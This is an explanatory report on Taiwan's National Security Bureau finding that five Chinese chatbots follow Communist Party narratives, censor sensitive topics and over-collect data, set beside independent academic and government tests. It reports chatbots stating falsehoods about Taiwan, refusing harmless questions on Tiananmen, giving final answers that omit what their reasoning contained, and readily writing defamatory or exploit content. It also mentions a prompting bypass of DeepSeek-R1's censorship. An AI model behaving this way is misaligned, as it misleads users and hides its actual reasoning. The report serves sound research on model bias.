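# Taiwan's National Security Bureau on Chinese chatbots and Communist Party narratives

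## What the National Security Bureau tested and found

On 16 November 2025 Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau (NSB, 國安局), reported on five Chinese AI chatbots. It found that their answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and leave out words and events the party treats as sensitive. It also found that the apps collect too much user data, and it advised the public not to download them. Most of the detail comes from two press accounts, one in the Taipei Times and one from Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency. The Focus Taiwan article, *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025), quotes the NSB's English press release.

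Each of the five products comes from a different company. DeepSeek is named after its developer. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) describes it in *Controlling information in the age of AI* as the most downloaded AI app in China since early 2025. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao (豆包). The search company Baidu makes Wenxin Yiyan (文心一言), often called just Yiyan, or Ernie in English. Alibaba makes Tongyi Qianwen (通義千問), which the press shortens to Tongyi or Qwen. Tencent, which also runs the messaging service WeChat, makes Yuanbao (元寶).

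Most of the answers the NSB objected to concern Taiwan itself. Taiwan has its own elected president, legislature and armed forces, and Beijing has never ruled it. Its official name is the Republic of China, after the state that governed the mainland until the Communists won the civil war in 1949. Beijing claims the island as a province, and most countries do not formally recognise Taiwan as a state. A sentence like "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" is therefore a CCP narrative, meaning a claim or framing that matches the party's official position. *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025), by Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, listed "Taiwan is a province of China" among the claims that Beijing wants the world to accept, a month before the same phrase appeared in the NSB's findings.

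A chatbot app is built around a model, the trained system that produces text. The app can add its own filters and collect data from the phone. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also publish open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run on their own machines without the developer's app or servers. People who run the files this way get the model's answers without the app's data collection.

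Hard censorship is a refusal, an error message or a stock reply in place of an answer. Scott Huang and Alan Lu of the broadcaster TaiwanPlus encountered it while testing DeepSeek for their report, *Chinese AI Models Present Security Concerns, Say Taiwan Authorities*. When they asked whether Taiwan is a country, DeepSeek immediately gave the stock reply that it is an inalienable part of China. When they asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre, the Chinese army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, DeepSeek replied that it could not answer. Soft censorship is an answer that leaves out or plays down important facts. It is much harder to spot because the reader has to know already what is missing.

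### An inspection in two halves

The NSB acted under the National Intelligence Services Act (國家情報工作法). It said it had reviewed international cybersecurity reports and intelligence, and had inspected the chatbots with the Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau and the Criminal Investigation Bureau of the National Police Agency. The inspection covered the security of the apps and the text they generate.

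The three agencies had run a similar security check before. In July 2025 they examined RedNote, TikTok, Weibo, WeChat and Baidu Cloud and found serious violations there too, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan intelligence agency warns of RedNote, TikTok data breaches* (2025). With the chatbots, they also had generated text to inspect.

Both parts of the testing used standards from elsewhere in the government. Four days after the announcement, the deputy digital minister, Isabel Hou, told a legislative committee that the NSB had worked under her ministry's framework. She added that the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center, which the ministry set up to assess AI products, had also run relevant tests. The Taipei Times (2025) reported her remarks, but no results from the centre.

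### App security

The inspectors tested the apps against version 4.0 of the digital ministry's Basic Information Security Testing Standard for Mobile Applications. They checked 15 indicators in five categories: what personal data an app collects, whether it asks for more permissions than it needs, how it transmits and shares data, what system information it extracts from the phone, and whether it accesses biometric data such as faces or fingerprints. Every app failed at least half of the indicators.

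| Product | Developer | Indicators violated, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | Alibaba | 11 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 10 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 10 |
| Yiyan | Baidu | 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 8 |

All five apps asked for location data, collected screenshots and device parameters (technical details of the phone), and forced users to accept unreasonable privacy terms. Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security (國家資通安全研究院) commented on the earlier round of social media apps in *中製 APP 資安風險高* and explained what such behaviour can mean for a user. Someone who looks up nearby clinics from home may give an app both their address and a hint about their health.

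These counts are the firmest part of the NSB's announcement. The NSB used a named standard with a fixed number of indicators and scored each product, so a security laboratory could in principle install the apps and repeat the tests. However, the press accounts do not break the scores down by indicator, so beyond the violations common to all five apps, readers cannot tell how Tongyi's 11 differ from DeepSeek's 8. Each violation also counts once, whether it is a badly drafted privacy clause or access to a user's biometric data. The scores therefore do not show that DeepSeek is the safest of the five.

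The NSB's main worry was that the apps send personal data back to servers in China, where the law obliges companies to hand it to the authorities on request. A request for location access makes such a transfer possible but does not show that the data left the phone. One of the five categories covers transmission and sharing, but the press accounts describe no measured traffic from any app.

The digital ministry disclosed more than the NSB did when it tested the map service Amap and three other Chinese apps in May 2026. 數位發展部's *高德地圖等4款中製App資安檢測* (2026) states that the apps came from Google Play, the App Store or official websites. It also describes the test items in plain words, including whether an app reads the clipboard, transmits data while closed, or sends data to servers inside China. Both tests used 15 items, but the ministry sorted them into four groups and the NSB into five, so a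 score of ten may not mean the same in both.

### The ten indicators for content

The NSB said it used ten indicators from the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center to assess the generated text. Press accounts of the inspection do not name them. 數位發展部數位產業署's *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024), a draft guide to evaluating AI products and systems from the digital ministry's Administration for Digital Industries, lists ten indicators. Audrey Tang, the digital minister when the centre opened, named the same ten in English. The draft defines all ten but gives a test procedure for only five.

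| Indicator | Meaning in the draft | Test in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Failures do no harm to people, property or the environment | None |
| Explainability | People can trace or describe why an input led to an output | None |
| Resilience | The system adapts to different environments, needs and conditions | None |
| Fairness | Equal treatment whatever a person's race, sex, political leaning or disability | Change one trait in a question, such as nationality or politics, and see whether the answer changes |
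| Accuracy | Output comes close to the true result | Look for vocabulary particular to Taiwan |
| Transparency | Users know enough about the system's purpose, training data and design | None |
| Accountability | The developer answers for what the system does | None |
| Reliability | Performance holds up under noise and unexpected input | Pick keywords out of a passage; cope with wrong or scrambled characters |
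| Privacy | Facts about individuals stay protected | Look for identity, telephone and card numbers in the output |
| Security | The system withstands attack, unauthorised access and misuse | Enter prompts written to extract hidden instructions or get round the rules |

It is unclear how these ten indicators led to the NSB's findings. None of them is about state censorship. Transparency and accountability mostly concern what a developer documents and takes responsibility for, which a tester cannot judge from a chatbot's replies. The accuracy test would detect mainland words for everyday things, but not a false statement about who governs Taiwan. Fairness is the most relevant indicator because its definition mentions political leaning. However, the fairness test checks whether answers change when a trait in the question changes, so a chatbot that gave everyone the same answer, that Taiwan belongs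 to China, could pass.

The NSB may well have used something better suited to the job than the draft, which was 20 months old by the time of the announcement and set out procedures for a first version of an automated tool. The centre has also scored models on a metric called "Taiwan values", which Wang mentions in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* without explaining how it works. If the inspectors applied a similar measure to the five chatbots, that would explain a good deal, but the press accounts of the inspection don't mention one.

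### What the inspectors found in the answers

The NSB grouped its content results into five categories, the first of which was political stance. It found that the chatbots' answers on relations between Taiwan and China, the South China Sea and international disputes tended to follow China's official line. In the NSB's examples, chatbots claimed that Beijing's central government currently governs Taiwan and that the island has no head of state, and one answer contained the phrase "highlighting socialism with Chinese characteristics". The NSB gave no examples to support its finding on the South China Sea.

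The reports differ on how often the chatbots sided with Beijing. The first Taipei Times account and Focus Taiwan's both said the answers "tended" to do so. Two days after the announcement, another Taipei Times (2025) report said the systems "uniformly" adopted CCP positions. The difference may only reflect a translator's choice, but no published figure shows whether the chatbots the inspectors tested took the party line usually or always.

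Second, the NSB classed the chatbots' statements about Taiwan's history, culture and politics as disinformation. All five chatbots produced the sentences "Taiwan is not a country" and "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", and called Taiwan "a province of China". Joseph Chen reports in *Taiwan labels DeepSeek, four Chinese AI models security threats*, an article for the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, that the label "China Taiwan" also appeared, and that such wording came up even in answers to historical or factual questions.

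The NSB quoted both false and one-sided statements as evidence of bias and disinformation, without distinguishing between them. Its strongest example is the claim that Beijing currently governs Taiwan, which is plainly false and easy for anyone to check. Whether Taiwan is a country depends on what makes a country, and governments that deal with Taiwan every day decline to call it one. The NSB can fairly complain when a chatbot presents Beijing's side of that dispute as fact, but that complaint is weaker than one about a false statement.

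Third, the NSB found that the chatbots avoided words such as "democracy", "freedom" and "human rights", and any mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre. From this it inferred that the Chinese government censors and controls the data systems behind the models. In Chen's version, the chatbots "avoided or removed" the terms. Removal suggests that a filter deletes text after the model has written it, whereas avoidance could mean that the model never produced the word. The Tiananmen result is easy to believe, because Huang and Lu got a flat refusal from DeepSeek on the same subject. The claim about "democracy" and "freedom" needs more support, because a missing word is evidence of avoidance only if the question called for it, and the press accounts do not include the questions.

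Fourth, the NSB found that the models easily write highly inflammatory content, defame people and spread rumours, and that others could exploit this to circulate illegal information. This is the opposite of the complaint about avoided words, which was that the models were too restricted. A chatbot that will write a rumour about any named person has weak safeguards against misuse. That is a real defect, but it is not evidence of bias towards Beijing. A developer could fix it by adding refusals, which would not improve the answers on Tiananmen. The NSB published no example of this kind of text.

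The last finding was a risk of remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. Chen's description is milder, saying that the models can write attack commands or basic exploit code under certain prompts. Either way, it is a security problem unrelated to CCP narratives.

### What the NSB disclosed about its method

The published accounts give little detail about how the content tests were done. Focus Taiwan, the Taipei Times and Chen do not report any of the inspectors' prompts, the number of questions, how many times each was asked, the model versions, or the rule for deciding that an answer was biased. With ten indicators and five products, there could have been a table of fifty results like the one for the apps, but the press accounts quote only a handful of phrases, most without naming the chatbot.

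The language of the test is also unstated, but it was probably Chinese. One sample answer appears in the press as "there is no so-called head of state in the Taiwan area" and elsewhere as "there is no such thing as a national leader in Taiwan", which look like two translations of the same Chinese sentence. Asking the same questions in English would be a somewhat different test.

The government's own draft guide is stricter on this point. In it, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' Administration for Digital Industries (數位發展部數位產業署) asks for the settings of any language model under test, including its temperature, which controls how much the wording varies from one run to the next. Because of this variation, testers need repeated trials to show that a chatbot usually says something, since a single answer shows only that it can.

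The NSB's most important omission is that it reported no results for ChatGPT, Gemini or any other chatbot from outside China, on either half of the inspection. Without them, readers can't tell whether eight violations out of 15 is unusually bad or ordinary for a chatbot app, or whether other models would write inflammatory text as easily. The government could have made the comparison, since the Ministry of Digital Affairs had already asked Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to submit language models to the evaluation centre, and Meta and OpenAI had given preliminary agreement. As an intelligence agency that looks for threats from China, the NSB may not have seen ranking every company's products as its job.

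Anyone can check some of this by asking the chatbots the same questions about Taiwan and Tiananmen that Huang and Lu asked, and seeing whether the same sentences come back. Tang pointed out that the evaluation centre can test models with open weights without the developer's permission, and a university or a newspaper can do the same. Such a test covers only the model, so if a filter in the app did the censoring, the downloaded copy may answer a question that the app refuses.

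## Whether state control explains the answers

The NSB took the words missing from the chatbots' answers as a sign of Chinese government control. This could be true in two ways. The state may direct developers to train or filter their chatbots to follow the party line. Or it may control only the newspapers and websites, so that any model that learns Chinese from the internet picks up the party's phrases without anyone having planned it. Only the first involves control of the model, and the second would affect American chatbots too.

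### What Chinese law asks of developers

Hung Pu-chao (洪浦釗), deputy executive director of the Cross-Strait Research Center at Tunghai University in Taiwan, told the Taipei Times that the answers reflect the constraints of Chinese law, not immature technology. The law requires adherence to the party's "core socialist values" and bans content that promotes separatism or disrupts national unity. Hung concluded that anything a chatbot writes about sovereignty or Taiwan's status "cannot legally deviate from Beijing's official position".

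The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which China's internet regulator and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, quotes their requirement to "uphold core socialist values" and their bans on content that "subverts state power" or "undermines national unity". Developers must also enter a model in a public registry before they offer it to the public, according to the security magazine War on the Rocks. The final text was milder than the first draft but kept the political duties. Kawashima's *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025), a study of how China balances regulation and innovation, describes an abrupt turn towards innovation between April and July 2023.

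Hung's argument about statehood is well supported. Beijing regards Taiwan's independence as separatism, so a chatbot that calls Taiwan a country puts its developer in breach of the rules. But the passages that CEIAS and Hung cite ban some statements without requiring others, so a developer might also comply if its chatbot refused to answer or gave a bland reply.

The national safety standard makes silence harder. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025, fifteen days before the NSB's announcement. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, which means that three of the five companies the NSB inspected had a hand in the rules. Its main demands on content are these:

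- Developers may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" information, and they must filter all training data.
- They must treat safety as a main measure of quality during training. The standard suggests a bank of test questions that provoke risky output, and fine-tuning on examples that trained annotators have labelled.
- At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed types of risk.
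- A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others.

The rule on refusals weakens the argument of Hung's critics. A question about Taiwan's history is hardly extreme, so the developer has to supply an answer that passes the safety test. Under the standard's accuracy criteria, developers should also align answers with "mainstream perception". Repeating Beijing's position is the safest way to meet all of these demands.

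The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any further processing. A filter in the app therefore doesn't help a developer meet it, which gives developers a reason to change the model itself. This could explain why downloaded models still give censored answers, even though the standard regulates services and not downloads.

On 14 July 2026, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported on a study which found that Beijing embeds official narratives in models through safety standards, cooperation between the state and companies, and model testing. The study is probably the July 2026 report by the Resilience Innovation Lab and Strategic China Policy Group that the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) summarises in its *Digital Rights Report* (2026). According to HRIC, the report found that China's AI safety frameworks treat departures from party-approved narratives as a security risk,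 which would mean that a chatbot fails a safety test if it contradicts the party's position on Taiwan.

Written rules do not show whether developers follow them. The translators of the standard, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, so the November 2025 standard cannot explain R1's behaviour, although an earlier one from February 2024 might. Researchers have to examine the models to find out whether developers shaped the answers.

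### Text that carries the party line by itself

The rival explanation is that governments can influence chatbots through the text companies train them on, even without instructing any developer. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that this already happens. They support this with six studies, five of them mainly about China.

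The researchers collected two sets of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that follow government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from the web. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of them.

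The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the models had memorized. They gave each model the first ten words of a twenty-word phrase typical of state-coordinated media and asked it to finish. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

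The third study is the most useful on cause because the researchers changed the training themselves. They took Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta with little Chinese in its training data, and gave it extra pretraining on Chinese documents. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched for topic and date, had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy", though it had not been instructed to favour the government. However, Llama 2 is a small and old model, and articles added at the end of training may have more influence than the same articles spread through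 a vast training set.

The remaining studies looked for the same effect in products people use. GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English, and the pattern held for real users' questions. The last study compared 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. Where the media were less free, the models described the government more favourably in the local language. Fortune (2026) reports that this study used 6,051 prompts and covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, all from American companies. The cross-country result is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues say that no single piece of their evidence is decisive. They believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional.

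An episode in Taiwan supports the same conclusion. In October 2023 a Taiwanese research institution withdrew a language model it had adapted for traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, apparently because of controversial answers. The Control Yuan, the government's watchdog, investigated and traced the dispute to a test model at Academia Sinica, the national research academy, trained on a Chinese dataset. Part of the problem was a shortage of alternatives. Taiwan's science council estimated that simplified Chinese, the mainland's script, makes up no more than 2% of the data in OpenAI's models, and traditional Chinese less than 0.1%. Lee Yuh-jye (李育杰), a researcher at the academy, told the Control Yuan it was no surprise if such models talked like China.

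No one suspects Academia Sinica of working for Beijing, yet its model could produce such answers, so a pro-Beijing sentence is weak evidence that a government ordered it. The case also shows that content from China can pass into another developer's model through reused data. Some of that content may have been shaped on purpose, so the case does not clear the Chinese companies.

Training text also does not fully explain the answers. Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, and a model trained on a lot of scripted news should readily praise the party. But that training does not explain why DeepSeek told the TaiwanPlus reporters that it could not answer a question about Tiananmen.

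### Three places where an answer takes shape

Developers can affect an answer at three points, and each leaves a different trace. In pretraining, a model learns language and facts from a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it how to answer and what to refuse. Finally, a service filter, which is software outside the model, can block or replace questions and answers.

| Where | Typical sign | In a downloaded copy |
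|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Official phrases and a favourable tone, often stronger in Chinese than in English | Remains |
| Post-training | Refusals and near-identical replies on particular subjects | Remains |
| Service filter | Error messages, blank replies, text that vanishes after it appears | Disappears |

The signs can overlap, because a model may have learned the sentence "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" from newspapers, and its developer may then have trained it to repeat that sentence whenever Taiwan comes up. The Chinese standard also covers the choice and filtering of training data, so even a slant that a Chinese model picked up in pretraining could be partly deliberate.

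### Refusals in the downloaded model

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, looked for questions that DeepSeek-R1 censors and other models answer. The comparison is necessary because every major chatbot refuses some requests. They found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the CCP. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful and only happened to mention China.

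They therefore built their own set. They took subjects from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then collected questions about them from Reddit and Twitter and generated others with GPT-4o. They removed any question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 flagged as unsafe, and of the rest kept only those that R1 censored. This left about 10,030 English prompts.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these prompts it left the reasoning empty. It gave a standard reply favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused in the other 2.7%. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times", then added a statement of confidence in reunification under the Communist Party.

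The researchers saw the same behaviour when they ran R1 on their own machines, so a service filter cannot be the only cause. Pretraining on state media may well explain the wording, but it cannot explain why the model skips its reasoning on selected subjects, because developers add the habit of reasoning in later training. The researchers also found a way of prompting the local model that got past the censorship in about 98% of samples. In most cases, then, the model could give another answer but had been trained not to.

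This is the best evidence that someone at DeepSeek shaped the answers, although it does not show who decided what. Developers sometimes train a new model on an older one's answers, and R1 could have picked up part of its behaviour that way. The 10,030 prompts also do not show how often R1 censors, because the researchers selected prompts that were censored. R1 is now an old model, but Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash also refused politically sensitive questions or "whitewashed" its answers.

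Slanted content may be harder to remove than refusals. In the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, testers found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's "information guidance", its policy of steering public opinion through what people read. We would expect this if the slant came from the pretraining data and refusals came from shallower training added later, but deliberate post-training on slanted answers could have the same effect.

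### Reasoning that does not match the answer

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 with its final answers. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects, each linked to at least one article that Chinese authorities had suppressed. They used the company's own online service, so both the model and any filter could affect the result.

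Twelve subjects, or 1.9%, produced no answer. Four returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned a blank reply. The error message is a clear sign of a service filter, since the service rejected the request outright. The blank replies probably have the same cause, but a technical fault could also produce them.

On 72 subjects, about 11%, R1's reasoning used words from the question but its answer contained none of them. In the researchers' printed example, the answer is clearly unrelated to the question. The mismatch was most common with legal institutions, politics and historical events, and never occurred with the environment or technology. It suggests a late intervention, either in post-training or by a filter between the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek has not said whether it has such a filter.

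The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and asked it to write the answers. Compared with V3's versions, R1's own answers played down transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation. R1's reasoning contained this material, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why R1 left it out.

The 11% figure is less reliable than it looks. The method would count an answer as suppression if it discussed the subject without repeating the words of the question. The comparison group of 20 harmless subjects produced no such answers, but if the true rate were 11%, a group that small would still produce none about one time in ten. Naseh and colleagues found no reasoning at all in censored replies, but this difference comes partly from their definition, which counted only replies without reasoning as censored.

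### Do the refusals follow the state's priorities?

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' refusals might reflect developers' general caution about politics. They asked ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community for help with political activity, changing only the setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. The gap also appeared among open-weight models.

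Another experiment varied whether a request criticised or supported the government, and whether it would help people act together. Collective action mattered more, and Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people onto the streets.

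The inherited-text explanation fits this result poorly, because a model that had merely absorbed praise for the government should help organise a rally supporting it. Refusing makes more sense if a developer, or the rules it follows, treats any crowd as a risk.

Liu and colleagues do not claim to have shown that regulation is the cause. Chinese and American models differ in their training data, design, developers' choices and the laws that apply to them, and the experiments cannot separate the effects of these differences. The models also refused some plain criticism that carried little risk of collective action. A company that fears punishment for saying too much may well censor more than the state asks, so a refusal does not necessarily reflect what officials want.

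### Which of the NSB's findings point to control

The refusals on Tiananmen are the strongest evidence for the NSB's inference. The subject is harmless to discuss, other chatbots discuss it, and Naseh and colleagues found that R1 itself refused to. The instant stock reply on whether Taiwan is a country is also strong evidence, at least for DeepSeek. The law gives developers a motive for both responses, and the tests show that they came from later training or from filters. Most of this evidence concerns DeepSeek, and the inference about Doubao and Yuanbao depends more on the law, which applies to all five companies.

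The words "democracy", "freedom" and "human rights" could be missing because a filter deliberately deletes them, or because a model trained on official prose uses them less. Phrases like "highlighting socialism with Chinese characteristics" fit both explanations, as does the claim that Beijing governs Taiwan when it appears in an otherwise ordinary answer.

Researchers could further separate the two causes by putting the NSB's questions to a model from before post-training and to the finished version, where the developer publishes the weights of both. A slant already present in the earlier model would come from the pretraining data or the developer's filtering of it, and one that appeared only in the finished model would come from post-training.

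## Whether independent tests agree, and whether other models do the same

The NSB published no results for chatbots from outside China, but other testers have compared Chinese models with American and European ones. They found that the Chinese models follow Beijing's line more often on questions about China and Taiwan. The size of the gap depends heavily on what the testers counted, and some Western models also did badly.

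### Ten questions about Taiwan

The public test closest to the NSB's is in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) by Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature who also teaches at National Taiwan University. In February 2026, Ko put ten questions to 17 models in Traditional Chinese and in English through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models. The questions included "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?", and simpler ones about the president, the capital and the national day.

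To pass, an answer had to avoid a list of phrases such as "province of China", "inalienable part" and "One China principle", and acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan), though a reference to the elected government could be enough. Evasive answers and error messages failed. The table gives the number of passes out of ten for all six Chinese models and four of the other eleven.

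| Model | Developer | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI, US | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, US | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | xAI, US | 5 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax, China | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI, France | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek, China | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba, China | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, China | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | Alibaba, China | 0 | 0 |
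| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek, China | 0 | 0 |

On average, the Chinese models passed 2.5 questions in Chinese and 1.7 in English, while the other eleven models passed 7.7 and 8.3. The failed answers contain the same sentences the NSB quoted. Qwen3 Max called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China" in some answers and returned errors for other questions, even when Ko asked for the date of Taiwan's national day. But MiniMax M2, a Chinese model, matched Grok 3 and outscored Mistral Large 3, so a model's country of origin does not reliably predict its score.

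Ko also gave each model an overall verdict. All six Chinese models failed, but passing required ten out of ten in both languages, and nine of the eleven other models failed too.

Like the NSB's findings, the pass rule mixes factual accuracy with a political standard, because an answer can fail for declining to call Taiwan sovereign. Because of its list of phrases, a strict reading of the rule would also fail an accurate answer, such as one explaining that Beijing calls Taiwan a province of China but has never governed it. This may have lowered the Western models' scores, since Ko found that their failed answers in Chinese often described the view of the People's Republic.

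### The claims about language

Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias, but only 12 scored differently in the two languages. Fifteen is the number of models that fell short of a perfect score, including Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1, which failed every question in both languages.

A more surprising claim, that Chinese models do worse in English than in Chinese, rests mainly on DeepSeek Chat, which failed four questions in English that it passed in Chinese and passed none in English that it failed in Chinese. Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 each did worse in English by one question, MiniMax M2 did better in English, and two models scored zero in Chinese, so they could not do worse. Ko interprets the weaker English results as a sign of propaganda aimed at foreigners.

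Ko checked this result with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the two languages gave different results. With *b* questions passed only in Chinese and *c* passed only in English, the formula is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). Here four questions differed, all in the same direction, so the formula gives 16/4 = 4 and a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. However, the formula is an approximation that works poorly with so few questions. If language made no difference, each of the four would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all four going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which is too high for the result to support a theory about foreign propaganda.

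Claude Opus 4.5, one of the tested models, helped design the questions, sent them to the models, analysed the results and drafted the paper. Ko discloses this and warns that it could favour Anthropic's models, although GPT-5.2 scored higher than any of them. Ko has also published the questions, the code and every answer, so anyone can mark the answers again under a different rule.

### False claims and refusals

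Four months before the NSB's announcement, Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested how chatbots handle falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested DeepSeek, Ernie, Qwen, Yuanbao and MiniMax on ten false claims that pro-Beijing sources had spread that year, seven of them about Taiwan. The NSB inspected all of these chatbots except MiniMax.

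In English, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 40% of answers, gave a non-answer in 20% and corrected the claim in 40%. In Mandarin, they repeated it in 42%, gave a non-answer in about 25% and corrected it in 33%. The headline figure of 60% therefore includes non-answers as well as falsehoods, and applies only to English.

Some of the answers closely match what the NSB found. When the testers asked whether Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, had a Chinese identity card, Yuanbao replied that there is "no such thing as a 'Taiwanese President'". All five chatbots described Sandy Cay, a reef that China and the Philippines both claim, as Chinese territory and left out the Philippine position. The NSB's finding on the South China Sea did not include an example like this.

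Lin and Sadeghi tested ten Western chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but on only two of the ten claims. All ten corrected the story about the identity card, and nine handled Sandy Cay well, while Meta AI said that China had seized the reef. With 19 good answers out of 20, the Western chatbots did clearly better than the Chinese ones on the same two claims. But this result can't be compared with the 60% failure rate, because the Western chatbots weren't tested on the other eight claims. The Chinese chatbots did much better on ordinary internet hoaxes. For example, four of the five recognised in English that a video did not really show Americans panic-buying Chinese televisions.

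RSF gave DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and got almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. It did not test any chatbots from outside China.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, made a more even comparison by giving every model the same questions. They wrote 145 questions on Chinese politics, drawing on events that censors had scrubbed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones each question, in most cases 100 times.

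When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Accuracy differed less, with between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' answers missing the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in Chinese detention, as a Japanese scientist.

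Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions from the set. The gap in refusals was much smaller on these questions, so the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more cautious about everything. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four, came out before China's 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower rate, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the difference.

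Their method is less suited to Taiwan. Pan and Xu point out that Beijing suppresses some subjects entirely but censors only particular views on Taiwan. A chatbot that answers a question about Taiwan with the official position does not add to the refusal rate.

### The American government's tests

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested how often three DeepSeek models, three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model agreed with Chinese Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. The percentages were fairly small. In one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 matched the party's talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models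 Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

CAISI's latest published test of this kind appears to be its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model from November 2025. For each question, CAISI measured what share of the relevant party talking points the answer agreed with. On average, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese score was level with that of R1-0528, a May 2025 update of DeepSeek R1 and the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI also compared Kimi with GPT-5 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. These scores cannot be compared with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had added questions.

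Like the NSB, CAISI is not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned it to look for Chinese propaganda in these models, and the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as evidence that "American AI dominates". Still, its findings are similar to those of Pan and Xu, who work at American universities and stop short of blaming the Chinese government.

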